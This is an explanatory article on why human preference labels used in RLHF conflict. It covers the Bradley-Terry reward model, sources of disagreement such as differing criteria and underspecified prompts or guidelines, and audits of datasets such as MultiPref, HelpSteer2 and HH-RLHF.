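# Inconsistent human feedback in AI alignment data: differing criteria and incomplete instructions

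## How preference labels become a reward, and where conflict enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a second model to predict them, and train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The people choosing often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. Some of this conflict comes from carelessness, and some from people who judge carefully but use different standards or know too little about the request to judge it by a common one. The usual training method does not distinguish between these cases.

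RLHF is one part of post-training, which is the training a model gets after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference data mostly shapes qualities that a program can't check, including tone, format and how much to say, and reasonable people differ on these.

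### From a user prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who judge model answers. They first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts (requests from users), the model produced four to nine answers and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one preference label, a record of which answer the annotator ranked higher.

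OpenAI used these labels to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a user prompt and an answer. In the last step, the language model being trained generated answers to new user prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

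The reward model's input is the user prompt and the answer, with no information about who judged the answer or by what criterion, such as correctness or brevity. Annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, and the label reduces all of these to one comparison.

### Whose preferences the labels stand for

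Annotators usually judge on behalf of principals, the other people or groups whose wishes the model should follow. InstructGPT had several principals. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling guidelines, which told annotators how to judge, and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the user prompts, but their interests can differ from those of their own users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform. They also acknowledge that these customers did not represent everyone affected by language models. The annotators were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

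The contractors could not see where an answer would appear, and OpenAI asked them to infer what the sender of each prompt wanted. Their labels were therefore partly guesses about someone else's preference, and two annotators with identical tastes can disagree on such a task because they picture different users. It is unclear how much annotators' own tastes also affect the labels. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

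### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and leaving the user prompt out of the notation, gives the form that reward models use:

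P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks A.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one label is

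−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. With a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen answer the loss is about 0.05. If the annotator chose the other answer, it is about 3.05. Confident errors cost a great deal, and this is why conflicting labels pull scores together.

### One 60/40 split, two explanations

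Suppose a user asks how to sleep better, a prompt Lambert uses to contrast two styles of reply. Answer A is long and complete, with steps for tonight, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. Answer B is one short sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. Sixty per cent of the labels on this pair favour A.

Write d for the score gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then

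−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, which reaches zero when σ(d) equals 0.6. The best-fitting gap is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Two different groups of annotators can produce the same 60% preference for A. In the first, each annotator is inconsistent and would pick A on 60% of occasions. In the second, each annotator is consistent, but 60% judge by completeness and always choose A, while 40% judge by brevity and always choose B. The loss depends only on the overall 60% share, so both groups produce a reward gap of 0.41 and a minimum loss of about 0.67, however many labels the developer buys.

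Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, made the same point about the model's foundations. They derived the formula from annotators who each judge deterministically but have personal biases, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. They noted that it can also be derived from fixed scores and random judgements. Their first derivation assumes that the difference in bias is drawn afresh for every pair. The second crowd violates this assumption, because an annotator who prizes brevity will lean towards the short answer on pair after pair. That pattern would identify the second crowd if the data showed which labels came from the same person, but pooled labels combine many annotators' choices without recording who made them or why.

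Real datasets have even fewer labels per pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labeled by a single contractor to save money, so no single pair labeled this way can show a 60/40 split. The reward model learns the split from many similar pairs, and gives long, complete answers a modestly higher reward in general.

The last training step then enlarges the lean. The reinforcement-learning objective in InstructGPT was, in its main part, the score minus a penalty,

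r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where x is the user prompt, y the answer, π the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. A model that fully maximised this would multiply the starting odds of A over B by e^(d/β). Take β = 0.1 as an illustration, and a starting model equally likely to write either answer: the odds become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1. A 60/40 split among annotators would turn into a model that writes the long answer 98% of the time. For the wavering crowd this is hardly a loss, since everyone leans to A anyway. In the divided crowd, 40% of the people now almost never get the answer they consistently chose.

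Majority voting can remove the split from the data entirely. If the whole crowd votes on the pair and the developer keeps only the winner, the dataset holds one label for A, whether 51% or 99% of the crowd preferred it. With only wins for A, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. The gap then depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer penalises large scores. Small panels have a smaller effect. Three random voters return a majority for A about 65% of the time, which raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.61.

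### Four sources of conflict

The simplest source of conflict is slips, such as misreading an answer, clicking the wrong button or ignoring the instructions. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees spoke more of fatigue and shortcuts than of cheating. Slips can also be systematic. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes safety tasks in which annotators should rate only the model's response but may rate the whole exchange, including the user's request. Training and checks are the natural remedy for slips.

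Unstable judgement is different because there is no mistake to correct. The annotator reads carefully and follows the guideline, but would still choose differently next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes one mechanism, in which annotators construct a judgement on the spot from whichever dimension is salient when both answers have strengths and weaknesses. In the sleep question, somebody who values both completeness and brevity may choose A today because B leaves out advice, then B tomorrow because A is too long.

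A third source of conflict is annotators who consistently apply different criteria. Those who favor completeness and those who favor brevity would repeat their choices if asked again, and closer attention would probably sharpen their disagreement. Training annotators does not eliminate such disagreements either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a preference-data project with a structured annotation protocol, reports repeatedly encountering pairs that were subjective or dependent on context, and expresses doubt that a single reward model can capture the range of preferences.

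Another problem is underspecification, where something that affects which answer is better is left open. It has two forms that are easy to confuse. An underspecified user prompt lacks information about the user. The sleep question, for example, is clearly worded but doesn't show whether the sender wants a tip before bed or a plan for the month. An underspecified labelling guideline lacks information about how to judge answers. It may require labellers to choose the more "helpful" answer without giving a rule for weighing completeness against length. Harvey and colleagues call the first form "impossibility" (the item gives too little information) and the second "ambiguity" (the instructions give too little). They separate the two because clearer instructions can repair only the guideline. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a related task, judging whether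 one sentence follows from another.

InstructGPT had both forms. Contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. They probably would not have marked the sleep question, so that figure may well understate how often a prompt does not settle which answer is better. The guidelines for OpenAI's final evaluations were detailed. They specified when a much more helpful answer should win despite being slightly less truthful, and they warned against "overly long or rambling answers". But they did not define "overly long", and they ultimately told annotators to use their best judgement. A guideline can fill a gap in the prompt, for instance with a rule to prefer the short answer when the user has not asked for detail. This makes the labels more consistent, but they then reflect the developer's choice rather than the user's.

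Incomplete guidelines and differing criteria are hard to separate cleanly as sources of conflict. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is ambiguous, but anyone who clarifies it must decide whose understanding of those values counts, which exposes the underlying disagreement.

Mistaking the cause of disagreement can harm annotators and leave the problem unfixed. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on annotation managers who often treated every low-agreement label as an error. These managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions or the items were at fault, the next batch of annotators will disagree in the same way.

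### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of conflict is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters the data, since two people who toss coins over a choice between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. The chance figure depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Two people who each pick the first-listed answer half the time would agree by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. When one label is much more common, chance agreement rises, so the same percentage agreement gives a lower kappa. In *Building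 Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models acting as judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but chance would have given 74.7%, so kappa (Fleiss' version, for more than two judges) was only 0.379. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is 50%.

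Neither statistic distinguishes the two crowds in the sleep example, because two annotators drawn at random from either crowd agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Asking each person to judge the pair twice would distinguish them, since members of the two camps would always repeat their answer, while waverers would do so 52% of the time if their two judgements were independent. High agreement can also mislead because, as Harvey and colleagues argue, annotators may all misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A team whose members all rewarded length without saying so would agree perfectly about the sleep question.

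### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) group these cases under the concept of hidden context, which is anything that influences a label but is not given to the reward model as input. They write the value of an answer a as u(a, z), where z represents the hidden context and is drawn at random for each comparison. The probability that A beats B is then the share of draws in which u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z), with ties counting half. In the divided crowd, z is the annotator's criterion, which is completeness with probability 0.6 and brevity with probability 0.4. In the wavering crowd, z is momentary noise in how the annotator values each answer. Averaging over z gives the same probability that A beats B, 0.6, in both crowds.

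All four sources of conflict fit this form. When an annotator slips, z is the lapse of attention, and when a user prompt is underspecified, z is the user the annotator imagined. The guideline can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined set does not receive the instruction behind each label. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT guidelines during the project, which creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Context is hidden only if the reward model does not receive it, so a criterion recorded with each label and given to the model would no longer be hidden.

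Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that scores fitted to pooled labels rank answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while the poorer students may lose information they need to afford college. The poorer students' labels could not have shown how much the information mattered to them, because a preference label records only which answer someone chose.

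## Audits of existing preference datasets

Before 2024, researchers had little chance to study disagreement between annotators in public preference data, because each pair in the released datasets had only one label. Either a single annotator had judged the pair, or the developers had merged several judgements before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with the help of their creators. They then read a sample of the disagreements and tried to identify the cause of each.

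### Two datasets with their conflicts intact

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two had a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. They also gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues count 189 annotators, while *ResponseRank* gives 227.

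For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had about 1,000 annotators in the United States score answers separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). At least three people scored every answer, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences by comparing the helpfulness of the two answers in each pair, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Their version has about 12,000 pairs because it includes the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA left out of its main release.

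Zhang and colleagues say that preferences diverge when annotators choose different answers and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers also report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so opposite significant preferences count sixteen times as heavily as ratings one step apart.

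The share of diverging pairs depends on how many people judge each pair. Suppose that all annotators agreed about which answer was better but clicked the wrong one 10% of the time. Three annotators would then split on 27% of pairs, and four on 34%. Some of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from panel size. Slips alone could in principle produce a diverging share of about a third, but the kappa values make that explanation unlikely. Annotators who slipped 10% of the time would reach a kappa of about 0.64 on a plain choice between two answers, far above that of either dataset, although the datasets' finer rating scales make this a rough comparison.

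### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in which they found each cause, with an example of each.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | 20% | 22% | A user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server, the other shows a command prompt. |
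| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words, the other 53. |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two answers compare regional styles of hot pot, one as a list of features and the other under a heading for each city. |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two answers give a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two answers explain Schrödinger's cat, and only one brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. |
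| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | A user asks about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer rejects the idea, the other lists some. |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | A user writes a sum in garbled characters. One answer calls it impossible to evaluate, the other offers an interpretation. |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refuses, the other joins in. |
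| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | A user asks why Latinos are privileged. The two answers challenge the premise in different ways. |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | A user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group. The answers name two algorithms known for other purposes. |

The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2 because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. In the necklace pair, for example, the long answer is also a numbered list, so an annotator who dislikes it may object to its length, its format or both. The four refusal categories also overlap, since two concern the reason for refusing and two concern what annotators compared the refusal with. Refusals matter much more in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

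Underspecification looks like a minor cause here, but the table may miss some of the conflicts it caused. If it contributed to 20% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, it affected about 8% of all pairs, and the corresponding figure for HelpSteer2 is about 5%. InstructGPT's contractors marked a similar share of prompts as ambiguous. But Zhang and colleagues used the category only for prompts with distinct valid interpretations, where each answer addressed a different one. The question about sleeping better would not qualify, and a conflict over it would probably count as verbosity. Somebody who prefers the short answer about necklaces may dislike long answers in general, or may picture a user standing in a shop. In the second case, the missing information about the user caused the conflict, but the table would not show it.

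### How firm is the 75% figure?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from this coding that individual preferences cause most disagreements. They report that factors such as complexity, verbosity or the interpretation of underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. This figure probably comes from the last row of the table. In HelpSteer2, 24% of the diverging pairs involve an error, so 76% do not. The same subtraction gives 86% for MultiPref.

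These percentages come from a small sample. Zhang and colleagues developed their categories on 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of the authors then coded 50 new pairs from each. The frequencies seem to be based on the 50, because nineteen of the twenty percentages are even, as percentages of 50 pairs must be. The one exception, 5%, may be a misprint. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error around 76% is about 12 percentage points, so the true share in HelpSteer2 could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. (With 100 pairs, the margin would be about 8 points.) The sample is large enough to support "most" but too small to support "over 75%". It is also too small to establish that errors are more common in HelpSteer2 than in MultiPref, since a gap of 10 points could easily arise by chance.

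The coders also disagreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is usually considered moderate agreement. For this measure, two coders agreed only if they listed exactly the same causes for a pair. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The coders had co-written the study, and outside coders might well have agreed less.

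A larger difficulty is that the category of errors covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or may weigh differently. Missing a fault is an annotator error, but if two annotators both notice it and one minds it more, they are applying different criteria. The categories also have no place for an annotator who skimmed both answers or clicked on the wrong one. If someone did this with the necklace pair, the obvious difference between the answers would still be their length, and the coders would probably have recorded verbosity. The 75% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of conflicts that are free of annotator error. That share could be lower because of unseen carelessness, or higher because some conflicts over errors are really about how much the errors matter.

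The study also has no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs, but answers from two different models will often differ in length or layout even when annotators agree about them. If coders found a notable difference in length in 40% of the pairs on which annotators agreed, finding one in 38% of the diverging pairs would explain very little about the disagreement. An easy way to check would be to mix agreed pairs into the sample without telling the coders which were which.

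HelpSteer2's separate scores provide some independent but ambiguous evidence about length. In the first round of annotation, Wang and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.342 for verbosity, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness. Annotators disagreed about how wordy an answer was, which is a separate question from whether wordiness is good or bad. In the final dataset, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Wang and colleagues take the low correlation to mean that length had little influence on their annotators. But it would also be low if half of them liked long answers and half disliked them, because the two preferences would cancel out.

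For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up to HelpSteer2, annotators wrote short justifications of their choices, and a language model checked these for 24 factors besides the five original attributes. Factors closely related to the attributes appeared in 90.1% of the justifications and stylistic ones in only 5.9%, which suggests that annotators seldom thought of themselves as judging style. The 5.9% does not contradict the 44% for verbosity, because verbosity was one of the five attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* attributes the low figure to guidance to concentrate on substance. The same guidance could also have affected which reasons annotators wrote down, regardless of what had influenced their choices.

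### Checking labels against a committee of reward models

Most preference data has only one label per pair, so auditors cannot look for disagreement between annotators. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead used eight existing reward models to audit HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored both answers in every pair with each model, and counted how many models gave the higher score to the answer that the human annotator had chosen.

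All eight agreed with the human label on 37% of the pairs, and four to seven agreed on another 37%. Only one to three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. Yeh and colleagues combine the last two groups and take the low or no agreement on over 25% of the dataset as a sign of unreliable labels. These two groups made up 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

To find the reasons, Yeh and colleagues gave 40 pairs from each of the four groups to a panel of three new annotators. Panel members could choose either answer or rate both good or both bad, and had to explain every decision. Like Anthropic's original annotators, they received no strict definition of helpful or harmless. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the explanations. The frequency of each source depended heavily on the kind of conflict.

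Of the cases where the original label conflicted with all eight reward models and the panel's majority, 64% were clearly mislabelled. In one, a user who already likes board games asked for other date ideas. The original annotator preferred an answer that focused on board games to one that suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

Differing thresholds accounted for 37% of the disagreements among panel members, the largest share, while mislabelling accounted for only 2%. For example, two models gave answers of little use when asked how to meet people in a new city. An annotator with high standards would reject both, while a more lenient one would pick the better answer. Differing criteria accounted for 29%. When one user wanted cleaner laundry, one model asked follow-up questions and the other gave general advice. Some annotators value the precise answer that the questions might lead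 to, while others want an immediate answer. Subjective requests accounted for 28%. One user asked for more things to do in San Diego, and one answer suggested Legoland and the zoo while the other suggested shopping and craft beer. Such requests are also underspecified, because which answer is better depends on what the user enjoys.

The last two sources are faults in both answers. When most of the panel rejected both, the reason was harmful advice in 39% of cases, false or irrelevant content in 36%, and differing criteria in the rest. The original annotators could not reject both answers, so some of their labels on such pairs may be close to random. These problems are partly due to the age of the data, since the answers came from the much weaker models of 2022.

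These results are closer to those of Zhang and colleagues than the headline about unreliable data suggests. Zhang and colleagues studied conflicts between people, and when Yeh and colleagues did the same, they also found that thresholds, criteria and subjective requests accounted for nearly all of them. The evidence from Yeh and colleagues is better in one way, because panel members explained their choices when they made them. But three people who have to justify every label are likely to make fewer slips than ordinary crowdworkers, so the 2% attributed to slips is probably too low for typical data. The high rate of mislabelling comes from pairs on which one person's label conflicted with eight models and then with a human majority. Even if 64% of the labels that conflicted with all eight models were mistakes, those mistakes would make up less than 5% of HH-RLHF. The remaining labels may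 include other mistakes, but the audit does not show that a quarter of the dataset is wrong.

### Can reward models serve as the standard?

Yeh and colleagues chose their eight "gold" reward models for their high scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. They argue that such models are less likely to have learned the errors in HH-RLHF than models trained directly on it. But according to their appendix, five of the eight had HH-RLHF in their training data. A model trained on mislabeled data tends to repeat the errors, so the committee of eight may have missed some wrong labels.

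The eight votes are also not independent. Seven of the models were trained at least partly on UltraFeedback or Nectar, two datasets whose labels came from GPT-4 rather than people. If GPT-4 has a bias toward some style of answer, most of the committee may share it, and a unanimous vote against an annotator could reflect little more than a difference between the annotator's preferences and GPT-4's.

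The problem would remain even if the models were perfectly independent. If eight reward models were each trained on a separate, large sample of labels from the divided crowd in the sleep example, all eight would score the complete answer higher. They would all contradict the 40% of labels that favour the brief answer, even though none of those labels is a mistake. The models would agree because they had learned the same majority preference, so their agreement cannot show that the minority was careless.

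Still, the more of the committee's models supported a label, the more often the human panel also preferred the chosen answer. The committee is therefore useful for deciding which labels to recheck, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that annotators recheck a label when every model opposes it. Their automatic cleaning method reverses all such labels without human review. This is hard to reconcile with their own coding of the overturned labels, in which they attributed more than a third to something other than a clear mistake.

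An independent standard would solve the problem, but there may not be one for preferences. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of methods for cleaning preference data, acknowledges that there is no ground truth for whether a preference label is correct. It instead judges each method by the models trained on the cleaned data, and proposes that future work build a benchmark with partly verified labels. People could verify the labels on the board-game pair fairly easily, but it is much less clear what it would mean to verify a label on the San Diego pair.

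### Why agreement appears to have risen

Reported agreement between annotators has risen considerably since 2022, when InstructGPT's annotators reached a kappa of roughly 0.45. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported a weighted kappa of 0.890 for a new NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs judged by over 6,400 annotators, with values ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual part to 0.897 for programming. The two statistics use different scales, but this explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest is due to disagreements being removed before agreement was calculated.

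In the first HelpSteer2 annotations, agreement between annotators on helpfulness had a kappa of 0.465. Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, including how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. They also dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three scores that agreed best when up to five people had scored an answer. Kappa rose to 0.706. They then removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores were still too far apart, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

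Clearer guidelines may well have resolved some of the conflict, but the published figures do not separate their effect from that of the filtering, which can produce agreement even among random judgements. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will choose the same one, so keeping the three judgements that agree best gives perfect agreement on every pair. Real annotators use finer scales and often number fewer than five, so filtering still inflated agreement in HelpSteer2, but by less.

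HelpSteer3-Preference, the 2025 dataset, uses a six-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair of answers, its developers keep the three ratings closest to one another and discard the pair if any two of these differ by more than 2. Ratings that favour the same answer never differ by more than 2, and opposite slight preferences (−1 and 1) differ by exactly 2, so neither leads to removal. Opposite preferences differ by at least 3 if either is stronger than slight, and the developers discard those pairs. Among the retained ratings, the rule therefore removes exactly the diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues studied. The kappa of 0.890 measures agreement after this step, so it is little evidence of how often the original annotators agreed.

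HelpSteer3-Preference explains that a large remaining disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Deleting the pair removes bad data if annotators missed something, but if the task was subjective, it removes evidence that users want different things, and anyone who later uses the dataset cannot tell that this evidence existed.

The strength of a recorded preference may depend on who organises the work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators hired through Scale AI mostly gave firm judgements, while those hired through Translated, who handled the multilingual part, gave more cautious ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either could affect counts of diverging pairs, which depend on separating slight preferences from firm ones.

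### Why a given annotator chose as they did

All of these audits infer annotators' reasons from their finished choices. For example, an annotator who preferred the 53-word answer about necklaces may like short answers, or may have thought that the user wanted one. She may also have liked its frank statement that the matter depends on personal taste, or lost patience with the longer answer. These explanations all produce the same label, but each calls for a different response from the developer. A careful reader of the two answers can list these explanations but cannot tell which is correct.

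The additional ratings in MultiPref narrow the possible reasons for an annotator's choice only a little. Annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, so an auditor can see whether someone who chose the short answer also considered it more truthful. But the ratings do not cover length or format, which Zhang and colleagues found to be among the most common causes of conflict. They also do not record why an annotator considered the short answer more helpful.

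Written justifications come closer to showing why an annotator chose an answer. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words, and Yeh and colleagues relied on explanations from their panel. These explanations record the reason a person was able and willing to give, which may not be what decided the choice. To learn whether an annotator who chose a short answer was applying a rule about length, a researcher would have to vary the length of the answers while keeping their content the same, and see whether the annotator's choices changed.

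## Asking the same annotator twice

A researcher can show an annotator the same pair again to test her choice without relying on her explanation. In the sleep example, this would separate the undecided annotators, who repeat their choice only about half the time, from the two groups with firm preferences, who always repeat theirs. If annotators agree with themselves much more often than with one another, lasting differences between them explain part of the conflict.

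In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, but with such a small sample, this gap could easily be due to chance.

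The 68% agreement has at least two explanations. Participants may have had a weak preference on every pair and picked their favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. A third judgement would not distinguish between these explanations, because all three would match 52% of the time in both cases. Every label carries some information if the preferences were weak, but most labels carry none if participants were often choosing at random.

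How much people waver also depends on the task. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured agreement on machine translations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When raters chose between two translations, alpha was 0.51 for the same rater asked twice and 0.24 for different raters, which suggests both wavering and lasting differences. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) wavered less. They scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and no repeated score moved by more than one point, although alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. (Random scores would fall within one point of each other 52% of the time.)

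An annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. The extra work of answering twice can also make annotators tired and careless, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes, citing the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort annotators' responses into four types, using ideas mostly from survey research and psychology.

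A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were barely related. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such responses or giving them less weight.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists have shown that people judge a treatment differently when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has 10% mortality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This fits the idea that people construct such preferences, though some participants may have forgotten their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues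 think constructed preferences can still be useful. If an annotator chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A.

A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale. It can be fixed by repairing the task or screening the annotators. The last type is a genuine preference, which should stay the same over time and when the wording changes. These are the responses Ghafouri and colleagues would train on, with methods that allow for differences between people.

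People can judge models inconsistently even when their principles are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 people their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But when these people talked to four models and then both scored and ranked them, their highest-scored model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, since agreeing with one's own statement is easier than reproducing a close judgement.

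### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, people scored models' answers in their own conversations on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of an annotator's score shifts. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

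The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. Its 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by nearly all the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of these pairs equivalent, but in the other four they expected one prompt to score higher. One prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, for example, and its partner also asks for the cat's injuries and decline. The count of 240 includes every gap of 15 points or more, even when the more harmful prompt got the higher score. By the researchers' own later coding, this was true of 106 of the 240. (The paper's main text and appendix define the coding differently, but only the appendix's version is compatible with the reported averages.)

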